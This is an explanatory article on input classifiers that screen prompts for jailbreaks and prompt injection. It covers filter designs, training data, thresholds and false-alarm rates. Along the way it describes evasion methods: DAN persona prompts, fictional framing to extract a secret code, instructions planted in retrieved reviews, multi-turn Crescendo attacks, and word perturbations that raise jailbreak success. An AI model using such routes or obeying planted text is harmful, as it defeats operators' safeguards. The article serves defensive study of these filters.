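# Input classifiers against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and why fictional framing gets past them

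## What an input filter does and what it is meant to catch

An input filter is a classifier that reads text on its way into a large language model and can block it before the model answers. Developers usually train the model behind the filter, called the protected model, to refuse certain requests. Users get past that training with cleverly worded prompts, and outsiders get past it by hiding instructions in emails or web pages that the model reads. Developers therefore put further checks around the model, and the input filter is the first of them. According to Microsoft's *Guardrails overview*, the company applies a system of such checks to nearly all the models it sells through its Azure cloud, but not to audio models.

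An input filter checks a user's query before the protected model writes anything. In the notation of *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes one such filter, the filter computes features h(P) from the text of the query P and turns them into a single safety score, s(h(P)). The system then usually compares the score with a fixed threshold (Min, Lee and colleagues, *HE-Guardrail*, 2026) and either passes the query to the model or returns a stock refusal.

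### One message through the system

For example, a shop's website might have a chatbot with standing instructions, one of which forbids it to reveal the staff discount code. When a customer types a question about kettles, the application fetches two product pages with customer reviews to help answer it.

The filter now has three texts to score, the customer's message and the two pages, and it can give each its own verdict. *Azure Prompt Shields guardrail*, a documentation page from the software organisation Mozilla.ai, gives an example in which Microsoft's filter clears one document and flags another that contains an instruction to email out stored passwords. In Microsoft's system, the customer's message and the pages can also reach the filter at different times. Microsoft lists four points at which a classifier can inspect an agent (a system in which a language model uses tools such as a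 search engine or a mailbox): the user's input, the agent's call to a tool, what the tool returns, and the final output. An agent that opens ten web pages can therefore give its filter ten more texts to score in the middle of a single task.

The operator, the company that deploys the chatbot, decides what happens after a positive verdict. It can have the system block the text, or only attach a warning label and let the text through. Microsoft records detection and blocking separately, in fields called "detected" and "filtered", and its sample response shows a jailbreak that the classifier detected but the system did not block. Operators use the labelling mode to log attacks, or to test a filter that would block too many ordinary customers. Microsoft offers only blocking for agents.

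If nothing stops the message, the protected model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's question and the two product pages as one sequence of text, and writes its answer. Some systems then run another classifier over that answer. The input filter can also run alongside the protected model instead of before it. Min and colleagues, who design filters for encrypted prompts, do this and withhold the answer if the filter flags the prompt. This shortens the customer's wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

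### Three different questions

Developers use input filters to detect at least three different things: requests for harmful or forbidden content, attempts to cancel or replace the rules the model works under, and instructions planted in documents such as web pages, emails or files. A filter that detects one of these well may be no use for the others. Microsoft's product handles them separately, with categories for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, a detector for attacks in the user's own prompt, and another for attacks in documents.

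The shop's chatbot shows how the answers come apart.

| Text | Requests something forbidden? | Tries to override the rules? | Document with planted instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks when the shop opens | No | No | No |
| Customer asks outright for the staff discount code | Yes | No | No |
| Customer declares the chatbot's rules void, then asks for the opening hours in pirate slang | No | Yes | No |
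| Retrieved review contains a line directing the chatbot to recommend one brand of kettle | No | No | Yes |
| Customer asks for a short story in which a shop assistant reads the real code aloud | Yes, inside the story | No | No |

The customer who asks outright for the code is not attacking anything, so a detector for override attempts should not flag the request. The pirate customer wants nothing forbidden, but an operator may well prefer to stop the message, since someone who can override the rules for a joke can also do it to get the code. The review with the planted line has harmless content and would pass any filter that looks for violence or hate. A text can also fit more than one category, as when a customer declares the rules void and asks for the code in the same message.

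A general-purpose filter would wrongly judge even the blunt request harmless, because none of Microsoft's four harm categories covers discount codes. What is forbidden depends on the operator's policy, so some operators also check whether a request is in scope. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that does this with an allowlist of the classes of request an agent exists to handle and a blocklist of malicious inputs, known attack patterns and, if the operator wishes, anything off topic. A shop could name the discount code in the blocklist, but it would still need a filter that recognises the request when a customer words it as something else.

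### Jailbreaks, injections and framing

A jailbreak is a prompt that a user gives a model to get it to do what its developer's rules forbid. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in text that the model will process, to make it act against the person or company it works for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack by the involvement of a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI, and compares it to phishing.

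Sources disagree on whether a jailbreak is a kind of prompt injection. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection" in September 2022, used it to mean mixing trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. He named it after SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs a stranger's input as a command. He treats jailbreaking as separate, and wrote a post about the confusion between the two (Willison, 2024). OWASP, a security organisation whose lists of software weaknesses many companies follow, uses the term more broadly. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* calls an injection direct when the user's own prompt changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, and indirect when the text comes from an outside source such as a website or file. On that definition, a jailbreak is one form of prompt injection. According to SC Media, OWASP tied injection closely to jailbreaks in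 2023 and had distinguished direct from indirect injection more clearly by 2025.

Willison's narrower sense is more practical for anyone building a filter, because the two attacks arrive through different channels and look different. An instruction to ignore earlier rules looks suspicious when a user types it, but inside a product review almost any instruction addressed to the chatbot is suspicious, even a polite and sensible one. The protected model cannot be relied on to make this distinction itself. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre points out that a language model has no built-in separation between data and instructions, and it lists detection among several methods that try to add one on top.

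A framing attack presents a forbidden request as something acceptable, such as a story, a role, a research project or a routine task. Kumari's *Explained* lists a fictional character, a researcher and a cybersecurity expert as typical disguises for jailbreaks. The customer who wants a short story about the discount code is using a framing attack. Framing can occur in prompt injection as well as jailbreaks, since an outsider can present an injected instruction as ordinary business.

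Roleplay can mean giving the model a new persona or asking it to write fiction, and a filter may treat the two quite differently. Microsoft's detector has a "Role-Play" class, which covers prompts that assign the model a new persona free of its existing limits, or that attribute human feelings and opinions to it. Assigning a persona of that kind is an attempt to override the model's rules, and usually an obvious one. The request for the short story leaves the shop's chatbot in its usual role, writing fiction for a user, so a filter that checks for attempts to override the rules would correctly find none.

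### The persona jailbreaks of 2022–23

The best-known early jailbreaks used personas. Though now history, they established the popular idea of a jailbreak and supplied many of the examples on which researchers first tested filters. In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Reddit users began sharing a prompt that cast the chatbot as "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a character with no restrictions. Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* (2023) credits the first version to a user called walkerspider, whose DAN confidently gave a date and time that ChatGPT had no means of knowing. Vice reported that others soon used the character to produce swearing, slurs and conspiracy theories.

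Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, made the first systematic study of jailbreak prompts. They gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and found that users had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. The team then combined jailbreaks with forbidden questions in 13 areas and tested them on six models. The most effective prompts succeeded 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of those had been online for more than 240 days.

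Shen and colleagues tested three external filters available at the time, and they barely helped. The best, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, cut the attack success rate by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other two cut it by 0.030 and 0.019. Part of the reason is probably that moderation tools of that generation checked for harm by looking for text in predefined undesirable categories, while much of the text in a persona prompt is about rules and characters.

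In the ChatGPT version of 6 November 2023, about 71% of the collected jailbreaks succeeded less than one time in ten, from which Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. The safeguard depended heavily on wording. When they changed 1% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.517. It reached 0.778 with 5% of the words changed and 0.857 with 10%.

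In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. Willison (2026) reports that the trigger was a jailbreak that Anthropic described as potentially narrow and not universal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a first framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks that defeat cybersecurity safeguards. According to Kumari, it scores what capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, and how easily people can find and use the technique.

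### Why developers put a separate classifier in front

The most obvious reason to filter prompts before they reach the model is cost, since rejecting a request saves the operator the expense of generating an answer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) makes this saving central to its case for checking prompts early. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) proposes a small filter that runs locally, so prompts need not go to an outside service and the delay stays short. *Persona Guardrail*, however, compared four designs and passed over the cheapest in favour of a language model with 30 billion parameters, because simpler filters needed constant upkeep or handled unfamiliar requests badly.

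A separate filter is also easy to change. A developer can retrain or replace it without touching the protected model, whereas retraining a large model to resist a new attack is slow and may alter its behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI says its staff quickly update its automated monitors for prompt injection when new attacks appear. Min and colleagues note that a prompt filter works even when the protected model is a black box, so a company can guard a model it reaches only through another firm's interface.

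An input filter also runs before the model answers, so blocking a request leaves no half-written text to withdraw from the customer's screen. If the filter blocks a planted instruction, an agent never receives it and cannot act on it.

Willison writes that vendors of these filters typically claim to catch 95% of attacks, but that in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". Both OpenAI and the Mozilla.ai documentation describe the filter as one layer among several, which supports much of his point.

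### What the filter has no access to

An input filter judges a prompt before the model has answered, so it cannot use the answer as evidence. Cai and colleagues give a case in which Llama Guard 2, a guard model (a language model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe), let through a disguised request for fabricated news meant to spread panic. The protected model then complied. The same guard model can flag such an exchange when it reads the prompt and answer together, because the answer makes explicit what the prompt concealed. Llama Guard 2 caught 71.6% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks aimed at one version of Llama 3 when it read only the prompts.

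To make up for the missing answer, they give the prompt to several very small language models, and the guard model reads their rough draft answers along with the prompt before the large model responds. This lowered the miss rate by 32.4% on average compared with reading the prompt alone, while accuracy on harmless prompts stayed at 98%. The benefit varied greatly between settings, with a standard deviation of 32.92%, as large as the average gain.

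An input filter also cannot determine the user's purpose, which is a more basic limitation. A new employee who has lost the staff discount code and a customer who wants a bargain may type exactly the same sentence, and a classifier that reads only that sentence must give both the same score. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, lists a family of filters that try to infer the intent behind a prompt rather than analyse its surface, but they infer it from the wording, which an attacker controls.

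Many filters also score one message at a time, without the rest of the conversation, so an attacker can spread a request over several messages. Someone after the discount code might ask how long staff codes usually are, then what this season's begins with, then whether it ends in a number. Min and colleagues single out these multi-turn attacks as especially hard for existing filters. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described one called Crescendo, which starts with innocuous questions and leads the model step by step towards restricted content. Kumari reports that, by the researchers' account, fewer than ten exchanges could be enough.

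## How the classifiers are built and trained

Input filters range from programs that count words in under a millisecond to language models that take more than half a second to generate arguments for and against classifying an input as an attack. Nearly all are trained on texts labelled as attacks or harmless, so what a filter catches depends on those examples as well as its design.

### Linear classifiers on word statistics

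PromptScreen, a filter against jailbreaks, uses a method that predates large language models. According to *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), PromptScreen normalises the text, converts it into TF–IDF features and passes them to a linear support vector machine (SVM), as part of a multi-stage pipeline.

TF–IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency, gives a word more weight if it occurs often in the message and rarely elsewhere. In its basic form, the weight of a word t in a message d is

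tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

where tf(t, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the message, N is the number of training messages, and df(t) is the number of training messages that contain the word. If 9,500 of 10,000 training messages contain "the" and only 50 contain "disregard", a single "the" gets a weight of 0.05 and a single "disregard" gets 5.3.

The message has now become a long list of numbers, x, with one entry for each word in the vocabulary and a zero for each word the message lacks. The SVM multiplies every entry by a coefficient and adds up the results:

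z = w · x + b

The classifier labels an input as an attack if z is positive and as harmless if z is negative. If the system needs a score between 0 and 1, it can pass z through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns 0 into 0.5 and 3 into 0.95.

Training consists of finding the coefficients w and the constant b. The usual SVM picks the values that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))

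where yᵢ is +1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless message. The sum adds a penalty for each training message that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the coefficients small, and C sets the balance between the two.

The features need not be whole words. The largest feature set that Majhi and colleagues tried had about 20,000 entries: single words, pairs of words, runs of three to five characters, and eight hand-made measurements such as the share of capital letters. Runs of characters are useful because a misspelled or partly encoded word still contains some of them. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) uses only these runs, keeps at most 15,000 of them, and records whether each one occurs but not how often. The finished classifier is a table of coefficients compiled into the program. It returns a score in less than a millisecond, and a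 developer can look up which fragments raised the score. It doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't order it to change its verdict.

Linear classifiers are cheap to run. In tests by Majhi and colleagues, a fine-tuned encoder cost 45 times as much per request as a linear SVM, and a language model with two billion parameters cost 80 times as much.

They do badly on unfamiliar vocabulary, however. When Majhi and colleagues trained on four public collections of prompts and tested on five others, every classifier of this kind scored below 0.43 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A word that never occurred in training adds almost nothing to a classifier's score, and 72% of the unfamiliar attacks were confidently classified as harmless. This is a serious problem for cascades, in which a small classifier decides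 the easy cases and passes only the uncertain ones to a larger model, because a confident mistake never reaches the larger model. Part of the drop probably comes from a change of task, since two of the test collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist largely of plain harmful requests, while much of the training material was jailbreak wording.

The ranking reversed when the team disguised the attacks with swapped letters, misspellings and invisible characters. A classifier that applied decision trees to the same kind of word statistics then beat the fine-tuned two-billion-parameter model by more than 26 F1 points on a 100-point scale.

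### Small fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a neural network that converts each piece of a text into a list of numbers reflecting both that piece and the text around it. Developers take an encoder already trained on large amounts of general text, add a small classification layer, and train the combined network on labelled prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the detector from the security company Protect AI, and PIGuard all start from versions of DeBERTa, an open encoder from Microsoft. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced PIGuard under its original name, InjecGuard.

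A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens and puts a special marker at the front. The encoder processes all the tokens together, and its final output for the marker is a vector h that stands for the whole text. The classification layer then computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

and the system compares p with its threshold. The formula has the same form as the linear classifier's, but the network computes h from the words in their context, where TF–IDF only counts them. During training, the network adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss

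L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless text. An attack with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes weigh most.

Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. According to Meta's model card *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M*, the larger model classifies 512 tokens in 92.4 milliseconds on an A100 data-centre chip, and the smaller one takes 19.3 milliseconds. The hosting company Groq lists the larger model at $0.04 per million tokens, or about two thousandths of a cent for a full 512-token check.

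Both sizes process at most 512 tokens at a time. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens, so a typical one might not fit. Meta advises developers to split longer texts into segments and scan them in parallel. The sample code in Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* instead cuts the text off at 512 tokens. An operator who copied it for the shop's chatbot would leave the end of a long product review unscanned.

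Meta also modified the standard tokeniser, because attackers can insert spaces or break up words to turn a familiar phrase into unfamiliar tokens. It then added a penalty to the loss, based on a quantity called energy. Prompt Guard 2 computes a raw score for each label, z₀ for harmless and z₁ for attack, and the energy of a text is usually defined as −log(e^z₀ + e^z₁). A harmless prompt with raw scores of 1 and −1 has an energy of about −1.1, and one with scores of 10 and −10 has an energy of −10. The model labels both correctly, but Meta penalises large negative energies on harmless prompts, which discourages the second result. According to Meta, this stops the model from fitting the harmless training texts too closely.

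On Meta's private benchmark, at a false positive rate of 1%, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of attacks and the larger version of the second caught 97.5%. Meta credits the new loss function, but it also expanded the training data between the versions, and outsiders cannot repeat the test.

Li and Liu addressed a different fault: detectors had learned to treat certain words as proof of an attack. The Protect AI model, for example, labelled a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning as an injection, with almost all of its attention on the word "ignore". To correct this, Li and Liu first train a model in the ordinary way, then feed it every token in the vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the model flags shows a bias. They then use GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, to write harmless sentences containing one, two or three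 of the flagged tokens, and add 1,000 of these to the training data. Their detector, PIGuard, averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary texts and harmless texts with trigger words, 30.8% better than the next best open detector.

Encoders of this type detect only a narrow range of attacks. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious only if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not it asks for anything harmful. The first version had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped that label as too broad to be useful. Protect AI says its model does not detect jailbreaks at all. By Meta's definition, the customer's request for a story containing the discount code is harmless.

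### Guard models that write a verdict

A guard model is much larger, usually with billions of parameters, and gives its verdict as generated text. Meta's Llama Guard established a layout that many others follow. For the shop's chatbot, the input would have four parts:

1. The task, which is to decide whether the customer's message breaks any of the rules below.
2. The policy, a numbered list of rules, the first of which forbids giving customers staff-only information such as discount codes.
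3. The customer's message, between markers that show where it begins and ends.
4. The answer format, which is the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", the numbers of the broken rules.

The model continues this text with its answer. The system can simply read the word, but it gets more information from the numbers behind it. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write. Comparing the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" gives

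p = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

which is the sigmoid of the difference between the two. The operator can therefore set a threshold on a guard model just as on an encoder.

Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard vary the layout.

| Guard model | What it reads besides the user's text | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
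| Llama Guard | A numbered list of harm categories | "Safe", or "unsafe" with the categories |
| ShieldGemma | A written guideline, for example on harassment | Yes or no |
| WildGuard | The model's answer, if there is one | Three verdicts: harmful request, refusal, harmful answer |
| Granite Guardian | The definition of a risk, such as jailbreaking | Yes or no |
| Qwen3Guard | A list of harm categories | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with the category |

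Qwen3Guard's middle label leaves the operator to decide how strict to be about borderline texts.

Developers train these models with the same cross-entropy loss, applied to the tokens of the correct verdict. The policy is part of the input, so an operator can rewrite it without retraining the model. But the training examples cover the developer's own categories, so a new rule about discount codes may work less well than the original rules about violence.

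*SelfGrader* skips this training. It asks a general model to grade the maliciousness of a prompt from 0 to 9, converts the logits of the ten digits into probabilities, and calculates the average grade weighted by these probabilities, s⁺. A second query grades harmlessness in the same way and gives s⁻. The final score is ½s⁺ + ½(9 − s⁻), so a prompt graded 7 for maliciousness and 3 for harmlessness scores 6.5. Combining the two queries should reduce the effect of how either one is worded.

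Comparisons on general harm datasets suggest that guard models pick up far more of a prompt's meaning than small detectors do. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that on AEGIS2.0, a safety dataset from Nvidia, Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 of 0.773 for unsafe prompts and Prompt Guard 2 only 0.085. Much of that gap exists because Prompt Guard 2 was not built to detect general harm.

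Corll objects to placing any model that follows instructions at the front of a system, because the text being checked may influence how the model classifies it. Some guard models have answered a prompt instead of classifying it. Corll recommends using instruction-following models in later layers, after a simple classifier has handled most of the traffic.

In August 2026, Meta still offered Llama Prompt Guard 2 and listed Llama Guard 4 as its current guard model, according to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page on its developer site. Researchers testing new filters that year also used Llama Guard 4 for comparison.

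### Written policies and reasoning before the verdict

Some newer filters depend less on fixed categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, takes any policy the operator writes and the text to judge, reasons through how the policy applies, and then gives a conclusion. The shop could describe its rule about discount codes in a paragraph and change it the same day. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, so the method suits operators whose rules are new or change often, or who have few examples.

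A general-purpose model can do the same job with good enough instructions. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompt an ordinary commercial model to check whether a retrieved document contains an injected instruction and, if so, to copy it out. Their program then searches the document for the copied words, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The agent can continue its task with the cleaned document, whereas a blocking filter would have ended the task.

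Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with planted instructions, Shi and colleagues measured a miss rate of 15.74% and a false positive rate of 11.24% with GPT-3.5, compared with 0.13% and 0.56% with GPT-4.1. These results are for four standard attack templates, all of which are fairly overt.

ARBITER, the guard model that Islam and colleagues propose, has a more rigid procedure for reasoning. It works through five steps:

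1. It writes the best case that the prompt is safe, in up to 24 tokens.
2. It writes the best case that the prompt is unsafe, again in up to 24.
3. It compares the two in up to 40 tokens.
4. It names the winner.
5. It gives the final label and, for an unsafe prompt, the phrases that made it so.

For the customer's short story, the first step might be to note that people often write fiction about shops, and the second to note that the story has to contain the real code.

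To train ARBITER, Islam and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model write these arguments itself, then fine-tuned the same model on them. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. An ordinary loss would average over every token, and since the arguments can take up 88 tokens, the single word of the verdict would count for about 1%. Islam and colleagues instead average the loss within each part of the output and then add the parts:

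L = L(label) + L(phrases) + 0.5 L(winner) + 0.2 L(alignment) + 0.1 L(reasoning) + 0.1 L(format)

The alignment term rewards a comparison whose internal representation resembles that of the argument for the correct side.

The new loss seems to account for more of the improvement than the two-sided argument. When trained and tested on AEGIS2.0, the model scored an F1 of 0.839 with an ordinary loss and no reasoning. Adding two-sided reasoning while keeping the ordinary loss lowered this to 0.778. With the new loss, the model scored 0.868 with one-sided reasoning and 0.871 with two-sided reasoning. The second argument helped more on some unfamiliar material. After training on another dataset, ToxicChat, the model scored 0.758 on AEGIS2.0 with one-sided reasoning and 0.801 with two-sided reasoning.

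The written reasoning also doesn't always match the decision. Two people checked 200 cases and found that the comparison disagreed with the final label in about 15% of them. ARBITER is also slower than a version without reasoning, taking 0.664 seconds per prompt on one H100 chip instead of 0.067 seconds. Islam and colleagues cite earlier work in which limiting a guard's reasoning to one sentence cut the extra delay from 170.7% to 34.9%.

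### DataSentinel's honeypot test

DataSentinel, which Liu and colleagues published in 2025, detects injections by testing whether a text diverts a model from its task, rather than by asking a model to judge the text. It instructs a separate detection model to repeat a secret string and ignore whatever follows, then adds the suspect text. If the output contains the string, the system treats the text as clean. Otherwise, it treats the text as an injection.

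An injection works by getting a model to abandon its instructions. If the suspect text is the product review with a planted line about one brand of kettle, a detection model that is easy to divert will start recommending that kettle and leave out the secret string it was told to repeat. An ordinary review contains no competing instruction, so the model repeats the string.

The method needs a detection model that readily follows injected instructions but is reliable on clean text, which is almost the reverse of what developers want from a protected model. Liu and colleagues train one by alternating two optimisation steps. In one, a simulated attacker searches for injected text that still takes over the protected model but lets the detection model repeat the secret. In the other, the team fine-tunes the detection model to fail to repeat the secret on those texts and to keep repeating it on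 clean ones.

The test suits documents better than customers' messages, because a customer's message is supposed to contain an instruction and could divert the detection model without being an attack. The method also does not measure whether a text is harmful. In the AgentDojo tests by Shi and colleagues, DataSentinel flagged only 0.10% of clean documents but missed 48.78% of contaminated ones.

### Where the training examples come from

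Most developers train their classifiers on several types of data. Meta says it trained Prompt Guard 2 on web text, ordinary prompts and instructions for language models, public sets of jailbreaks and injections, synthetic injections, and attacks that testers had used against earlier versions. Protect AI lists 22 public datasets by licence and adds injections based on research papers, security competitions and users' feedback. Its full training set is not public. In reply to timesler's discussion thread, *Details of training dataset(s)*, the developers said they balance transparency against confidentiality.

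Li and Liu published PIGuard's training data, which consists of 61,089 harmless texts and 15,666 injections. Nearly all of these texts come from 20 open datasets. The injections in those datasets were rarely in formats such as spreadsheets or log files, where an agent might well encounter them, so Li and Liu had GPT-4o-mini write some in 17 formats. These account for 435 of the texts.

Public jailbreak collections show how real users word their attacks, but they are repetitive and go out of date. Majhi and colleagues started with 56,271 prompts from nine collections, and removing duplicates left 43,523. One collection, JailBreakV-28K, supplied almost half of the original total, and the one by Shen and colleagues supplied more than a quarter. A classifier that uses such a mixture is trained on many variations of a few popular templates. Synthetic prompts can cover attacks missing from the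 collections, but they tend to share the style of the model that wrote them.

The harmless examples matter just as much as the attacks, because the classifier learns from them what normal input looks like. If they are mostly short questions and the attacks are mostly long and full of rules, the classifier can separate the two groups by length alone, without learning anything else about attacks. Corll found that classifiers trained on loosely assembled data relied on fragments of words such as "secret", "password" and "confidential". Such a classifier would tend to flag messages from customers who had forgotten their passwords.

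Corll's solution, the Mirror method, divides the training data into 32 cells, one for each combination of eight attack types and four languages. Within each cell, the harmless texts match the attacks in topic, format and approximate length. In an early experiment, classifiers trained only on matched data reached an average F1 of 0.837, compared with 0.788 for unmatched data. Mixtures of the two fell in between.

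The later version, trained on 5,000 texts, caught 95.97% of the attacks in a test set of 524 cases, while the small Prompt Guard 2 caught 44.35%. This shows that a very simple model can do well if its training data closely match the task. The comparison doesn't establish that word-fragment classifiers are generally better than encoders, because Corll built the test set by the same rules as the training set and counted disguised, indirect and other attacks that fall outside Meta's definition of an explicit override.

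Overlap between training and test data can inflate any of these figures. Corll found that 18.6% of the test cases were also in the training data for the unmatched classifier, and 7% for an early matched one. Protect AI's detector did worse on less familiar material. It reached 99.93% accuracy on the company's own evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues found that the detector missed 22.03% of contaminated documents and flagged 28.41% of clean ones.

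### Who assigns the labels

Training texts for injection detectors are often labeled by source. Everything in a jailbreak collection is labeled an attack, and everything in a set of ordinary instructions is labeled harmless, usually without anyone reading each text. This saves work, but any mistakes made in assembling the collection carry over into the labels. For example, a harmless roleplay prompt that somebody posted among jailbreaks is labeled an attack.

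Each text used to train a harm classifier needs a label. For the first Llama Guard, Meta's own specialists labelled about 14,000 prompts and answers. Other developers have a language model label the texts, or have one model write examples to specification and another check them. Li and Liu used both a model and human reviewers to build a test set of harmless sentences that contain suspicious words.

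A classifier learns the policy its annotators followed, and annotators following different policies disagree about what is unsafe. Islam and colleagues trained separate copies of ARBITER on three datasets and tested each copy on all three. The copy trained on WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, wrongly flagged 6.18% of the safe prompts in that dataset's test set but 38.45% of those in AEGIS2.0. The copy trained on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, missed 9.67% of the unsafe prompts in its own test set and 36.34% of those in WildGuardMix. The datasets also contain different prompts, so policy cannot explain the whole gap. Still, an operator who installs a guard model relies on the judgement of annotators who did not know the operator's customers.

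Developers usually correct a classifier by retraining it on new examples, and Meta recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard 2 on prompts from the application it will protect. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by keeping the examples outside the model. Its filter compares each new prompt with a store of known jailbreaks, and then with summaries of attack strategies that it extracts from research papers. When a prompt gets past the filter but a second classifier catches the harmful answer, the system adds that prompt to the store. Attacks that get past both are never added. The filter started with no examples, and its detection rate rose from 3.3% to 80% after 90 attack prompts on average.

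## Thresholds, false alarms and repeated attempts

The threshold an operator chooses determines which mistakes a filter makes. Suppose the shop's filter gives 0.9 to a message declaring the chatbot's rules void, 0.6 to a message from a customer who has forgotten a password, and 0.3 to the request for a short story containing the staff discount code. A threshold of 0.5 blocks the first two messages and allows the third. A threshold of 0.7 would allow the customer's message, and one of 0.2 would block the story request. No threshold sorts all three correctly, because the harmless message scores higher than one of the attacks.

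Four measures describe how well a filter does at a given threshold:

- The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of attacks that the filter blocks.
- The miss rate is the share of attacks that it lets through, so the two add up to 100%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it blocks.
- Precision is the share of blocked texts that really are attacks.

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. Only a better classifier can improve one without worsening the other. The comparison in *SelfGrader* includes an extreme case, a filter called QGuard that blocked every attack and every harmless prompt.

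Changing how a filter computes its score can have much the same effect as moving the threshold. The filter in *SelfGrader* let through 2.51% of attacks and blocked 1.91% of harmless prompts when it combined its grades for maliciousness and harmlessness. When it used only the maliciousness grade, it let through 1.16% of attacks but blocked 29.26% of harmless prompts.

### When attacks are rare

Precision also depends on how common attacks are, which the operator doesn't control. In an invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, and 1,000 of them are attacks. The operator can choose between two thresholds.

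| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.05% |
| Attacks blocked | 950 | 600 |
| Attacks missed | 50 | 400 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Precision | about 9% | about 55% |

At the lower threshold, the filter makes a mistake on only one harmless request in a hundred, yet about ten out of eleven blocks are wrong, because harmless requests outnumber attacks by 999 to 1. The higher threshold removes 95% of the false alarms but lets through eight times as many attacks. If r is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

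precision = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

People who judge an alarm by its detection rate and ignore r commit the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson described the problem in 2000 for systems that detect intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that security researchers still don't clearly understand how low a false alarm rate has to be.

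The problem is often hard to see in benchmarks because attacks make up a far larger share of their prompts than of real traffic. Islam and colleagues tested one version of their guard model ARBITER on WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. Its detection rates were similar (86% and 88%), as were its false positive rates (6.18% and 5.19%), but its precision was 91.56% on WildGuardMix and only 56.48% on ToxicChat. By the formula above, this gap means that about 44% of the WildGuardMix prompts must have been unsafe, compared with about 7% in ToxicChat.

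*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows the same effect with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case. A detector with an AUROC of 0.879, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the cases were attacks. By the study's estimate, only 0.4% of its alerts would be true if attacks made up one case in a thousand. AUROC doesn't reflect this drop because it doesn't depend on the share of attacks.

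For this reason, *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) compared injection detectors at thresholds that allow very few false alarms. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the paper's own detector caught 65.3% of attacks and the best earlier one, Meta's first Prompt Guard, caught 9.4%. In the invented traffic above, both would block about 1,000 harmless requests, but the new detector would stop 653 attacks and Prompt Guard 94. The comparison somewhat favours the new detector because the team trained it on material from the same benchmark.

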